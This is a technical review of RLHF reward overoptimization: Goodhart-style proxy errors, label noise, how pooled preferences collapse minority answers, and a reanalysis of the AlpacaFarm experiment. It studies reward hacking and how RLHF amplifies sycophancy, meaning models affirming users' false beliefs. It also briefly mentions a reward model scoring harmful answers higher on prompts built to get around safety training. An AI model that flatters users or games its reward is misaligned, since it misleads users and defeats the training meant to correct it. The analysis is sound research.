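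Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study errors without an upper limit in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. When a heavy-tailed error and a light-tailed true reward add up to a very high proxy score, most of that score is almost certainly error. Under slightly stronger conditions on the tails, they prove that selecting for ever higher proxy scores returns the expected true reward to the starting model's average. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, they prove that the true reward grows without bound.

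The KL penalty does not prevent the heavy-tailed failure, because a policy can reach extreme scores with little divergence. If the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, a policy that moves 1% of its probability to errors above 1,000 raises its average proxy reward by at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.15. Moving 0.01% to errors above 100,000 also raises the average by at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.002. If the probability of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, either change would require a divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues show that under heavy tails some policy always achieves an arbitrarily high proxy reward with an arbitrarily small divergence, though they add that ordinary training may not find it.

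However, heavy tails are probably not the usual cause of overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues scored thousands of texts with two open reward models, and the scores for text from a language model looked roughly normal. One model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with extreme scores, but using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, at a divergence of more than 13. Both models are small and several years old, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not guarantee light-tailed errors.

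Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that the errors depend on the truth, so that responses with large positive errors tend to be bad ones. Even an error that averages zero at every level of quality can do harm. In one of their examples the proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses, but adds a normal error with a variance of 4 to those with true rewards between −1 and 1. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from the mediocre group, and however far selection goes, the expected true reward ends up no higher than 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1, the top of the group.)

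Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, extend the normal case to dependent errors. If the truth has variance a, the error has variance b, and their covariance is c, the multiplier on the proxy score becomes

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With c = 0, this is the earlier formula. Majka and El-Mhamdi consider cases where the truth varies more than the error, which keeps the multiplier positive. If the error varies more, the multiplier can be negative: with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, a proxy score of 3 implies an expected true reward of −0.75. Raising that proxy score lowers the expected true reward from the first step, because the relation between them is a straight line. For the true reward to rise and then fall, the relation has to change as the proxy score increases.

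Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case with a heavy-tailed error that is largest where the true reward is smallest. Selecting on the proxy then drives the true reward to its minimum, below the starting model's average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had earlier called Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful.

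Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward in their experiments mainly to unfamiliar responses, such as answers much longer than those the reward model learned from. The reward model's error is small on ordinary responses and grows as the policy moves away from them, which can explain why the true reward rises at first and then falls. Flipped labels can make this worse by giving the reward model less information, but a reward model trained on perfectly consistent labels has the same weakness.

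### How much improvement a set of labels can support

The formulas so far take the size of the error as given. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* starts from the number of comparisons M and asks how far any policy could raise the gold reward above the starting model's average, within a divergence budget K. The answer, apart from constants, is

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

and it has this form whether the labels are deterministic or drawn from the Bradley-Terry model.

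The proof assumes a simplified setting in which each possible response has an independent gold reward, normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each response is admissible for a given prompt with probability p, which represents how much labels collected for one prompt help with another. The experimenter chooses which pairs to compare without knowing the rewards, and the starting policy is also independent of them.

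Two separate arguments give the upper limit. Raising the mean of a normal distribution by d requires a divergence of at least d²/(2σ²), so a policy limited to a divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K). For the data limit, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are admissible for a given prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The highest of 2pM normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean. Neither argument depends on the accuracy of the labels, so both limits hold with or without noise.

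The proof that a policy can come close to these limits uses about √(2M) responses and compares every pair of them once. Deterministic labels reveal the full ranking. With noisy labels, responses are ranked by the share of their comparisons that they win. Each share averages many independent labels, so the errors largely cancel, and the gap between the chosen response and the best one shrinks to zero as M grows. Noise therefore affects the constant in front of the square root, but for very large M and K this difference disappears from the leading term.

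The logarithm makes the gain grow slowly with the amount of data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by 40%. If flipping 25% of the labels has the same effect as cutting their number fourfold, it lowers √(log M) by about 6% at 300,000 comparisons and 12% at 600. These percentages are only a rough guide to the effect of noise, because the theorem does not determine its constant precisely. When the noise is as large as the spread in rewards, the proof's bound on the loss from misranking drops below one standard deviation only with more than 10³⁵ responses. For the scaling to appear in practice, real datasets must behave better than the bound guarantees. The scaling did appear in the same paper's experiments, where noise had reversed a third of the labels.

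The theorem also describes a plateau in expected gold reward, not a decline. Its proxy scores each response by its expected gold reward given all the labels, and this already corrects for luck in the high scores. The proxy is therefore right on average about whichever response the policy picks, so a larger budget cannot lower the expected gold reward. A neural reward model has no such guarantee on unfamiliar responses. Independence between responses is another strong assumption, because a real reward model generalizes from one response to similar ones and can repeat one mistake across thousands of them.

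### Errors that raters share

Averaging removes slips only because one rater's slip says nothing about another's. Suppose each rater's judgment of a response has an error with variance v, and the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ. The average over k raters then has an error variance of

v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With v = 1 and ρ = 0.3, averaging ten raters' labels lowers the error variance from 1 to 0.37, and averaging a thousand lowers it to about 0.30, which is the limit however many raters are added. Disagreement among the raters reflects only the part of the error that averaging removes. If ρ = 1, the raters agree perfectly and the whole error remains, so a high agreement rate is not evidence that the labels are right.

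Sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are false, is a plausible example. Suppose a user writes that a wrong answer is probably right, and raters compare two responses, one that agrees and one that corrects the mistake. Raters may favor the one that agrees because it seems kinder or more supportive. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when such a preference ends up in the trained model.

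They first prove that training makes agreement more common exactly when agreeing correlates positively with exp(proxy reward / β) across the starting model's responses. Under light optimization, this condition reduces to agreeing responses having a higher average proxy reward than correcting ones. They then trace this difference in reward to the labels. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting response, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one, and they average these log-odds over pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, agreeing responses have a higher average proxy reward exactly when the average log-odds is positive.

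The proof assumes the raters' preference probabilities are known, as if the developer had collected infinitely many labels. Hiring more raters from the same population therefore cannot help, since it would only measure their shared bias more precisely.

Optimization can greatly enlarge a modest bias. Suppose raters favor the agreeing response 60% of the time and the starting model agrees half the time. The score gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and with β = 0.1 the trained model agrees 98% of the time. Randomly flipping 25% of the labels halves the gap to 0.20, and the model then agrees 88% of the time, so the flips weaken the effect without changing its direction. The gap would be larger still if every rater always preferred agreement, even though the raters would then never disagree with each other.

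The degree of disagreement can also affect which response the reward model favors. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose raters favor the agreeing response 60% of the time against nine corrections, but only 1% of the time against a tenth, excellent correction. The average log-odds is slightly negative (−0.09), so the reward model leans towards correction. A majority vote would record nine wins for agreement and one loss, without recording how close the nine were, and a reward model trained on those labels could easily lean towards agreement. In this case, a deterministic judge would discard the information in the split votes.

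Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They added such a belief to factual questions and had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling produced more sycophantic answers on those prompts and fewer on the rest. These results are better evidence that rewards shape behavior than that raters' preferences shape rewards, because the experiment did not examine the labels used to train the reward models. The models may also have scored false answers highly because they could not detect the errors.

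Shapira and colleagues suggest that rater bias also arises because raters favor answers that match their own beliefs. They conjecture that this bias is strongest when people rate responses to their own prompts, as PRISM's participants did, because they are likely to hold any mistaken belief the prompt expresses. If other people rated the same responses, some would know better and disagree. A general liking for supportive answers would not produce this disagreement, and a simulated judge with the same liking could pass it on to the policy while giving consistent ratings.

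## Theory: how training on pooled preferences removes minority responses

Even with unlimited labels from unbiased raters, training can produce a model that gives nearly everyone the majority's answer. When a policy is trained on the reward model's scores, an answer favored by only a small majority of the labels can become the one the model gives almost every time.

### How 60% becomes 98%

Suppose a share p of raters prefers response A to response B, so that the fitted Bradley-Terry gap is ln(p/(1 − p)). Putting this gap into the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty gives

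trained odds = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

This is how a 60% preference for agreeing responses became 98% in the sycophancy example. If the model starts out equally likely to agree or disagree and β = 0.1, its odds of agreeing after training are the raters' odds, 1.5, raised to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. At β = 1, the model would have agreed 60% of the time, matching the raters' preference.

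Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, express the same result by making a response's probability proportional to its starting probability times p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer it. Dividing the expression for A by the one for B gives the odds above. They give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range of β, so ordinary training raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the trained model gives A if A and B start out equally likely.

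| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The top row covers near ties. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, raters hardly care which of two synonyms a sentence uses. The trained model would still choose one of them almost every time, so training can remove variety that nobody objected to.

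Removing the KL penalty would worsen the loss of diversity that Slocum and colleagues attribute to it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that maximizing the reward alone puts all the probability on the top-scoring response, even if only 51% of raters prefer it. A better objection to the penalty is that its single coefficient, β, controls two effects. KL divergence equals the cross-entropy between the trained and starting models minus the trained model's entropy. The cross-entropy term keeps the trained model close to the starting model, while the entropy term rewards it for spreading its probability widely. A developer who lowers β to let the model move further from its starting point therefore also weakens the incentive for variety.

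Slocum and colleagues give entropy its own weight, α. The trained model's odds are then the raters' odds raised to the power 1/α, multiplied by the starting odds raised to the power β/α. When α = 1 and the starting odds are even, the trained model matches the raters' split for any β. In their experiments, values of α between β and 1 worked best.

### A judge that never varies

If a deterministic judge prefers A, p is 1 and the odds p/(1 − p) are infinite. No finite score gap therefore fits the labels exactly, and the best policy never gives B. This holds for every β, as long as the starting model sometimes gives A.

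Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues made this argument about deterministic preferences in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024). They added that small samples can have the same effect. If 80% of people prefer A and three people label the pair, there is about a 50% chance that all three will choose A. In that case, the fitted policy will rule out B completely.

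In practice, this result is less extreme because reward models underfit, learning finite reward gaps where an exact fit to the labels would require infinite ones. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that this makes standard RLHF more robust than Direct Preference Optimization, which has no separate reward model. But the protection is slight at the usual values of β. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 3 would still produce a policy that favors A by about ten trillion to one.

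The paper's own method, IPO, replaces the log-odds of a preference with its probability, which cannot exceed 1. If the judge always prefers the same one of two responses and both start equally likely, the trained policy gives the preferred response 62% of the time at a penalty weight of 1, and 99% at 0.1. The developer can therefore use the weight to control how far the policy moves, but a small weight still nearly eliminates the other response.

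In theory, mode collapse can occur even when raters agree, if training gets close to the optimum. The strongest of the three claims about disagreement, that the failures occur only when raters disagree, is therefore false for mode collapse. Consistent labels produce it more readily than divided ones, and a developer who takes a majority vote before training turns a 60% preference into a unanimous one.

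However, the same deterministic judge gives the collapsed model a high score. To detect that training turned a view held by 60% of the population into 98% of the output, an experimenter must know the original share, which requires a simulated population with known preferences.

### Preference collapse and the matching regularizer

Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case in which a trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. They trace it to a starting model that strongly favors one response, and it can occur at β = 1 even with a perfectly accurate reward model. Suppose raters favor A by 60 to 40. If the starting model favors A by 99 to 1, the trained model gives B less than 1% of the time. If the starting model instead favors B by 99 to 1, the trained model gives A only 1.5% of the time, even though most raters prefer it.

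Xiao and colleagues examined how lopsided starting models are by generating two responses to each prompt and comparing their probabilities under two small language models. One response was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. Length may explain much of the difference in probability, because every additional word lowers the probability of a text. These figures probably overstate the imbalance between kinds of answer, because they compare two exact wordings. A model might give long answers half the time while giving any particular long answer a tiny probability.

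Their remedy is to replace the KL penalty with a term R(π), where π is the probability the policy gives a response. They look for an R that makes the best policy give each response a probability proportional to exp(reward). With two responses, such a policy reproduces the raters' split. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero leads to the equation πR″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0, and its solutions are

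R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The constants C₁ and C₂ do not affect which policy is best. The remaining term, averaged over the policy's responses, is the entropy. The method therefore maximizes reward plus entropy, with a fixed weight of 1 on the entropy and no term involving the starting model.

Leaving out the starting model can let nonsense take up much of the probability, because most possible strings of words are nonsense and there are so many of them, even if each has a low score. Xiao and colleagues found that one of their two models produced unreadable text, so they applied the entropy term only to responses with at least a minimum probability under the starting model and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

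With the best minimum for each setting, this version reduced the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's by 13 to 41% across two models and three values of β. Measured by entropy, the text was less varied than with standard training in every setting.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Xiao and colleagues match the policy to the reward model. This helps people only if the reward model represents their preferences, and with three or more responses, one set of scores may be unable to represent them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when labels depend on *hidden context* (information that influences raters but does not reach the reward model, such as the rater's identity).

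With unlimited data and equally frequent comparisons of every pair, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by *Borda count*, a response's average chance of winning against the others. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the score the model gives the response, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

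The Borda winner can differ from the response with the highest average utility. Suppose raters compare three answers to the question about sleep: a short one, a long one with headings, and the same long answer as a single paragraph. 60% of the raters want brevity, 40% want detail, and every rater always picks the answer with the higher utility for them.

| Answer | Utility to the 60% | Utility to the 40% | Average utility | Borda count |
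|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Long with headings | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Long and unbroken | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The short answer has the highest average utility and beats each of the others by 60 to 40. The answer with headings has the highest Borda count because everyone prefers it to the unbroken version. Without the unbroken version, which is nobody's favorite, the short answer would have had the highest Borda count.

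The fitted scores put the answer with headings 0.31 above the short one. Starting from equal probabilities, a policy trained at β = 0.1 gives the answer with headings 95% of the time. In this case, training nearly eliminates the short answer, which is the majority's favorite. With the matching regularizer, the policy would give the answer with headings 51% of the time, the short one 38% and the unbroken one 11%, although 40% of people favor the answer with headings, 60% favor the short one and none favor the unbroken one.

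Borda counts also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the 60% falsely ranked the answer with headings last, its count would fall to 0.40 and the short answer would win.

Pooling also loses information about how strongly people feel. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college admissions chatbot learns from customers, most of whom are well off and slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. Training makes the chatbot give less information about grants, even though this information would help poorer students far more than it would inconvenience the others. They also prove that no method can always recover how responses rank by average utility from comparisons alone, however many there are. If the hidden context only adds random noise with the same distribution for every response, pooling preserves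 the ranking under mild conditions, much as it does with random flips.

Hidden context can arise even when raters share the same values. Half the labels in Anthropic's dataset record which response was more helpful, and half which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on both halves and tested it on prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The model scored the harmful response above the safe one on 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that output a distribution of scores, which can show where the labels conflict.

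### How far a pooled policy can fall short

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far pooling preferences can lower average utility. For a given population, it divides the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve by the average utility of the trained policy. A method's *distortion* is the largest such ratio over all populations. Each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. A constant s multiplies the utility gaps, so a higher s makes choices more consistent.

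If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

even with infinitely many users. This is about 1.1 at s = 1, 2.5 at s = 5 and 5 at s = 10.

A numerical example based on their proof shows why. Suppose s = 5 and 20% of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and nothing from any other. The other 80% get nothing from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. The labels for every pair of responses then split almost exactly 50 to 50, because the 20% have strong preferences and are nearly certain to choose the special response, while the 80% have weak preferences and lean only slightly against it. The special response has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, but it can't be identified from the labels.

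The guarantee gets worse as raters become more consistent. When a user occasionally chooses the response they like less, the choice shows how close the two were. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) note in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that fully deterministic comparisons no longer reveal how strong a preference is. A deterministic judge therefore removes the information in a rater's Bradley-Terry inconsistency, although learning from that inconsistency takes many more labels.

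An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It trains a policy that no other policy within the same divergence limit would beat on average in the raters' comparisons. In the sleep example, with no limit on divergence, average utility would be 0.72, but the policy would always choose the short answer, even for the 40% who want detail.

Standard RLHF has a distortion of at least roughly s for large s, and with a divergence limit the distortion can grow exponentially in s. In the example behind the exponential result, raters mostly compare responses A and B with a third response that the starting model almost never gives, so the scores of A and B depend mainly on how often raters prefer each one to the third. A tiny minority that loves B can lift B's score above A's even when A has far higher average utility. The policy can do little except choose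 between A and B.

Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the compared responses come from the starting model, as is standard. According to Brodkey and colleagues, Oko and colleagues (2026) partly answer this by showing that distortion grows at most in proportion to s if the developer also caps the fitted rewards.

These bounds all describe worst cases, and real populations may be much easier to serve. Brodkey and colleagues used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and trained policies on one simulated comparison per person. The simulated raters were deterministic except for ties, and the worst-case bound is infinite in that limit. Pooled Nash learning nevertheless had a distortion of only 1.28 for the worst-served of six overlapping groups, meaning that the best fixed mix of coffees for that group would have given it 28% more utility. Serving the four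 coffees at random, as an untrained policy would, gave 1.12, so pooled training left the worst-served group worse off even though it raised average utility across the population.

### When one answer is correct

Matching a population's shares is a poor goal when the population is split over a fact. If 60% of raters recognize the right answer, a matched policy is wrong 40% of the time, while the policy trained at β = 0.1 is wrong less than 2% of the time. Slocum and colleagues accept that extra weight on the majority can help when disagreement comes from random error, because it works like a majority vote. Xiao and colleagues require matching only for prompts without a single correct answer. In a second study, Brodkey and colleagues had a language model play different personas and rate six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. A policy that gave all six equally often did worse than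 pooled Nash learning, with a worst-group distortion of 1.74 compared with 1.36, partly because two of the answers were false.

The same amplification makes errors more common when most raters are wrong, as with the sycophantic answers in the previous section. Variety can also help on questions with a correct answer if the user can check several attempts. Slocum and colleagues describe a geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use one technique and 40% use another, but only the second works. A matched policy would have a 92% chance of trying the second technique at least once in five attempts. If training had raised the first technique's share from 60% to 98%, that chance would be only 8%.

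On matters of taste, matching the split in users' preferences can satisfy fewer people than always giving the response most users want. If 60% of users want a short answer and the model gives one to a random 60% of all users, only 52% get the kind they want. Always giving the short answer would satisfy 60%. Matching spreads the disappointment more evenly and suits someone who wants to see a range of views, but it does not tailor the answer to the person asking. Brodkey and colleagues illustrate the benefit of tailoring with two equally common types of user who want opposite responses. Any fixed mix of the two responses gives an average utility of one half, while a policy that knows each user's type can give everyone the response they want.

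## The AlpacaFarm experiment

The claim that overoptimization depends on rater disagreement goes back to a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues. They built AlpacaFarm, a simulator that let researchers test training methods on cheap labels from language models before paying for human ones. Policies got worse when they were optimized too far against human labels. The same decline appeared with a noisy panel of simulated raters, but not with a single GPT-4 judge.

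The models in the experiment are now several generations old, and researchers would choose different judges today, but later work reused parts of the design. For example, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used AlpacaFarm's data and also trained its reward models with 25% label noise.

### Three sources of labels

The starting policy was LLaMA 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned it on 10,000 instructions with example answers, then had it write two answers to each of 10,000 new instructions. They collected labels for these pairs from three sources.

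One source of labels was crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Thirty-four candidates took a test of 25 comparisons on which most of the paper's student authors had agreed. The researchers hired the 16 who matched the authors more than 70% of the time, and later dropped one whose labels matched GPT-4's only about half the time. Workers could mark an answer as only slightly better, and did so for about 18% of pairs, but the training treated these labels like any others.

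Another source was a pool of 13 simulated raters. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Their prompts differed in format and in the examples they included, and one GPT-4 prompt asked for long answers while another asked for short ones. All 13 ran at temperature 1, which makes the output partly random. To imitate the inconsistency of individual people, Dubois and colleagues also flipped 25% of the pool's labels by replacing a random half of them with coin tosses, which match the original label half the time.

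The last source was a single GPT-4 prompt at temperature 0, though its output was still not fully deterministic. The simulated raters tended to favor whichever answer came first, so the researchers randomized the order.

For each source, Dubois and colleagues trained a reward model and optimized against it in three ways: best-of-n sampling, a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the policy on its own best-of-n answers. They then measured each policy's win rate, the share of its answers to 805 instructions that a judge preferred to Davinci003's. The judges came from the same source as the labels, except that the pool judged without flips.

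### Where win rates fell

With human labels, win rates rose and then declined as the proxy reward increased. The noisy pool produced the same pattern. With GPT-4's labels, win rates kept rising, so a researcher who relied on that simulation would have optimized for too long.

The GPT-4 judge was also misleading about which method worked best. It put best-of-1,024 well ahead of PPO, but with human labels and human judges, PPO won 55.1% of comparisons and best-of-1,024 won 50.7%. The noisy pool put PPO first, as humans did, but only by 46.8% to 45.0%. Each figure has a standard error of nearly two points, so the pool did not clearly distinguish the two methods.

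The simulator's rankings of 11 systems had a correlation of 0.98 with the human rankings. Five of the systems were existing models, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA without fine-tuning, and these are easy to rank. Among the six that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves, the correlation was 0.94, which corresponds to one neighboring pair in the wrong order.

The size of the decline in human win rate under best-of-n is less certain. The paper reports a human win rate of 51% for best-of-16 in one table and 50.7% for best-of-1,024 in another. If these are separate measurements, drawing 64 times as many answers barely changed the win rate. But they may be one measurement described in two different ways.

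To explain the results, Dubois and colleagues measured how much each source's labels for the same pair varied. Their "variance" is the probability that one label differs from the majority of three others.

| Source of labels | Variance |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 |
| Pool of 13 with 25% flips | 0.43 |
| Pool of 13 without flips | 0.26 |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 |

Measuring agreement with people would not have revealed these differences. The pool without flips matched the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker, and one GPT-4 prompt reached 68%. According to the documentation of *AlpacaEval*, a later evaluation tool from the same group, the human agreement rate and the human variance express the same measurement. A crowdworker who matches the majority 66% of the time differs from it 34% of the time. A simulated judge's agreement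 rate does not determine its variance, because the judge can match people's majority as often as a person does and still be far more consistent than people are.

Dubois and colleagues suggested that variability among human labels partly explains the decline, because it produces a worse reward model. In their paper, they stated the more general finding more strongly, calling variability "necessary" to capture important features of training and reporting no overoptimization with GPT-4. In the slides for a talk later that year, they wrote that GPT-4's feedback "doesn't lead to much over-optimization".

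### Random flips or different raters

The noisy pool combined two kinds of disagreement, which Dubois and colleagues tested separately in an appendix. They trained reward models on labels from GPT-4 and from the pool, with and without flips, and compared the models using best-of-n sampling.

| Judge | No flips | 25% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | Win rate keeps rising | Win rate rises, then seems to fall |
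| Pool of 13 | Win rate keeps rising | Win rate rises, then falls most strongly |

Random label flips produced overoptimization even with a single judge, but using thirteen raters with different models, prompts and preferences about length did not. The experiment therefore supports a role for random label noise more than one for differences between raters. It is weak evidence that a simulation needs raters with different values, although the paper's main text describes what a simulation needs more broadly, as annotator variability.

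Still, the comparison isn't quite fair to the pool, because the amount of disagreement changed along with its kind. To see this, suppose each label departs from a judge's usual answer with probability q, independently of the others. The majority of three labels is then wrong with probability m = 3q² − 2q³, and

variance = q(1 − m) + (1 − q)m

The pool's variance of 0.26 corresponds to q = 0.2. Flipping 25% of its labels raises q to 0.35 and the variance to 0.43, which matches the measured value. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives a variance of about 0.38 after flips. GPT-4 as a single judge with flips was therefore considerably noisier than the 13 raters without them. A pool whose raters differed more might also have caused a decline.

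The pool was also an imperfect model of human differences. Dubois and colleagues found that most of the variation among its members came from differences in the underlying language model. Many disagreements were therefore probably between better and worse judges, rather than between raters with equally reasonable tastes. Only two of the 13 members had explicit instructions to prefer something different, with one favoring long answers and the other short ones.

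### How the flip rate was chosen

Dubois and colleagues tried flip rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35%, and higher rates generally produced more overoptimization. They chose 25% because it was the lowest of these rates that produced the effect. The similarity between the noisy pool's curve and the human curve is therefore partly a result of that choice. It shows that noise can reproduce the human decline, but not that people's labels contain that much noise.

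The variances are a more independent check, and they don't fit well. By the calculation above, flipping about 11% of the pool's labels would have matched the crowdworkers' variance of 0.35. If disagreement is concentrated on certain pairs, the matching rate rises to about 15%. A rate of 17.5% would have made the pool at least slightly noisier than people, yet it did not produce overoptimization. If these estimates are right, the decline with human feedback must also have had another cause, such as errors that the crowdworkers shared or quirks in the reward model.

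This argument has two weak points. First, Dubois and colleagues do not specify which judge's labels they flipped when comparing rates. If they flipped GPT-4's labels, the rate that matches human variance is about 22 to 24%, close to the one they chose. Second, the human variance comes from the evaluation set, where raters compared a policy's answer with another model's. Each training pair contained two answers from the same model, which people may find harder to tell apart, so human training labels could have had a variance above 0.35.

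### What the GPT-4 result can support

The evidence that a consistent judge prevents overoptimization comes from the GPT-4 runs, which drew at most 1,024 answers, for a KL divergence of about 5.9. Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization with a deterministic judge, but they drew up to 60,000 answers, for a KL divergence of about 10. A win rate that is still rising at 1,024 answers may not have reached its peak. The experiment also used only one model family and size, so it didn't test whether a smaller or weaker reward model would have failed sooner on the same GPT-4 labels.

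The number of labels is another complication. All the reward models learned from 10,000 comparisons, but with 25% of the labels flipped, these may carry no more information about close pairs than 2,500 clean ones. Dubois and colleagues did not train a reward model on 2,500 clean GPT-4 labels. If training against that model had also led to overoptimization, the decline would result from too little information, of which disagreement is only one possible cause.

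The GPT-4 judge also evaluated the policies trained on its own labels, so it could not detect a decline caused by preferences of its own that people don't share. To detect one, human judges would have had to score the GPT-4-trained policies at several stages of optimization, but the paper gives a human win rate for only one of them.

Using the same source for labels and evaluation is less of a problem in the human runs, because the policy was supposed to satisfy the crowdworkers' opinions. But the entrance test favored crowdworkers who agreed with the authors, and the later exclusion removed someone who disagreed with GPT-4. Both steps could have removed careless workers, people with unusual tastes, or both. An unfiltered group would probably have disagreed more, and imitating it could require a different flip rate.

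The PPO runs also differ in the coefficient on the KL penalty, which Dubois and colleagues set to 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for simulated ones. They explain that the right value depends on the scale of the reward and on when training stops. The scale of the reward does not affect best-of-n, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the winner unchanged. This makes the appendix's best-of-n comparison easier to interpret than the PPO curves.

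PPO also changed answer length differently under human and simulated labels. Answers from the starting policy averaged 278 characters. With human labels, the average was 683 after 40 steps, then fell to 624 after 80 and 496 after 200. With the noisy pool, it rose from 638 after 20 steps to 863 after 80. Both sets of policies overoptimized, but perhaps in different ways, and the weaker KL penalty could account for some of the difference. The experiment did not measure the variety of the policies' answers, so it provides no evidence about mode collapse.

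### A faithful simulator or a good model

Dubois and colleagues also asked whether people would like the answers of a policy trained in simulation, with no further training on human labels. Crowdworkers compared answers from several policies with Davinci003's.

| Policy | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|
| PPO on human labels | 55% |
| Best-of-16 on human labels | 51% |
| PPO on GPT-4 labels | 50% |
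| Starting policy | 44% |
| PPO on noisy pool labels | 43% |

Training with the noisy pool reproduced the decline seen with human labels, but people liked the resulting policy no better than the starting one. Training with GPT-4's labels did not reproduce the decline, but it produced an improvement of about six points. Dubois and colleagues call this a trade-off between a simulator's faithfulness and the performance of the models trained with it. They recommend the noisy pool for comparing methods that will later use human labels, and a single consistent judge for training a model to deploy directly.

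The advice is sensible, since flips add errors that a deployed model shouldn't learn. But the policy trained on the noisy pool's labels and the one trained on the crowdworkers' labels were 12 points apart, which casts doubt on how closely the pool imitated the crowdworkers. If the imitation had been close, the two policies should have been about equally good.

Random flips alone don't easily explain that gap. When the pool judged without flips, PPO raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%, almost as large an improvement as crowdworkers saw when PPO was trained on their own labels. The policy had therefore learned something that the pool rated more highly than people did. The majority of four labels from the pool differed from the majority of four crowdworkers' labels on 35 to 38% of pairs, compared with 33% for one of the best GPT-4 judges. Some of that difference arises because four-person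 majorities are unstable, but the pool's preferences also differed from the crowdworkers'.

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt was "Who made Berlin?" The starting policy answered that the German people did. The policy trained on the noisy pool wrote a long history in which the "Tubal and Jabal" tribes arrived around 2300 BC and the Romans later renamed the city "Berlinium". The policy trained on human labels gave a more plausible account, though it called Otto von Bismarck the city's mayor. The example shows how length and detail can make a false answer look thorough, but a single example can't establish which policy invented more.

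The trade-off could have come from the flips, the weaker judges in the pool, or both. To separate these causes, people would have had to judge policies trained on the pool without flips and on GPT-4 with flips, but the published comparison includes neither. If the weaker judges were responsible, a simulator could add noise to a better judge to imitate human inconsistency and lose less of the improvement.

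## Other simulations with and without label noise

In 2022, the year before AlpacaFarm, Gao and colleagues produced overoptimization with a judge that never varied. Later experiments repeated their set-up with and without label noise, and the results help show how much noise adds to overoptimization that can happen without it.

### A decline with perfectly consistent labels

Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 comparisons. They used each proxy to select or train the answers of a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. Two formulas describe the gold reward, measured from the starting policy's average, where d is the square root of the KL divergence:

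best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

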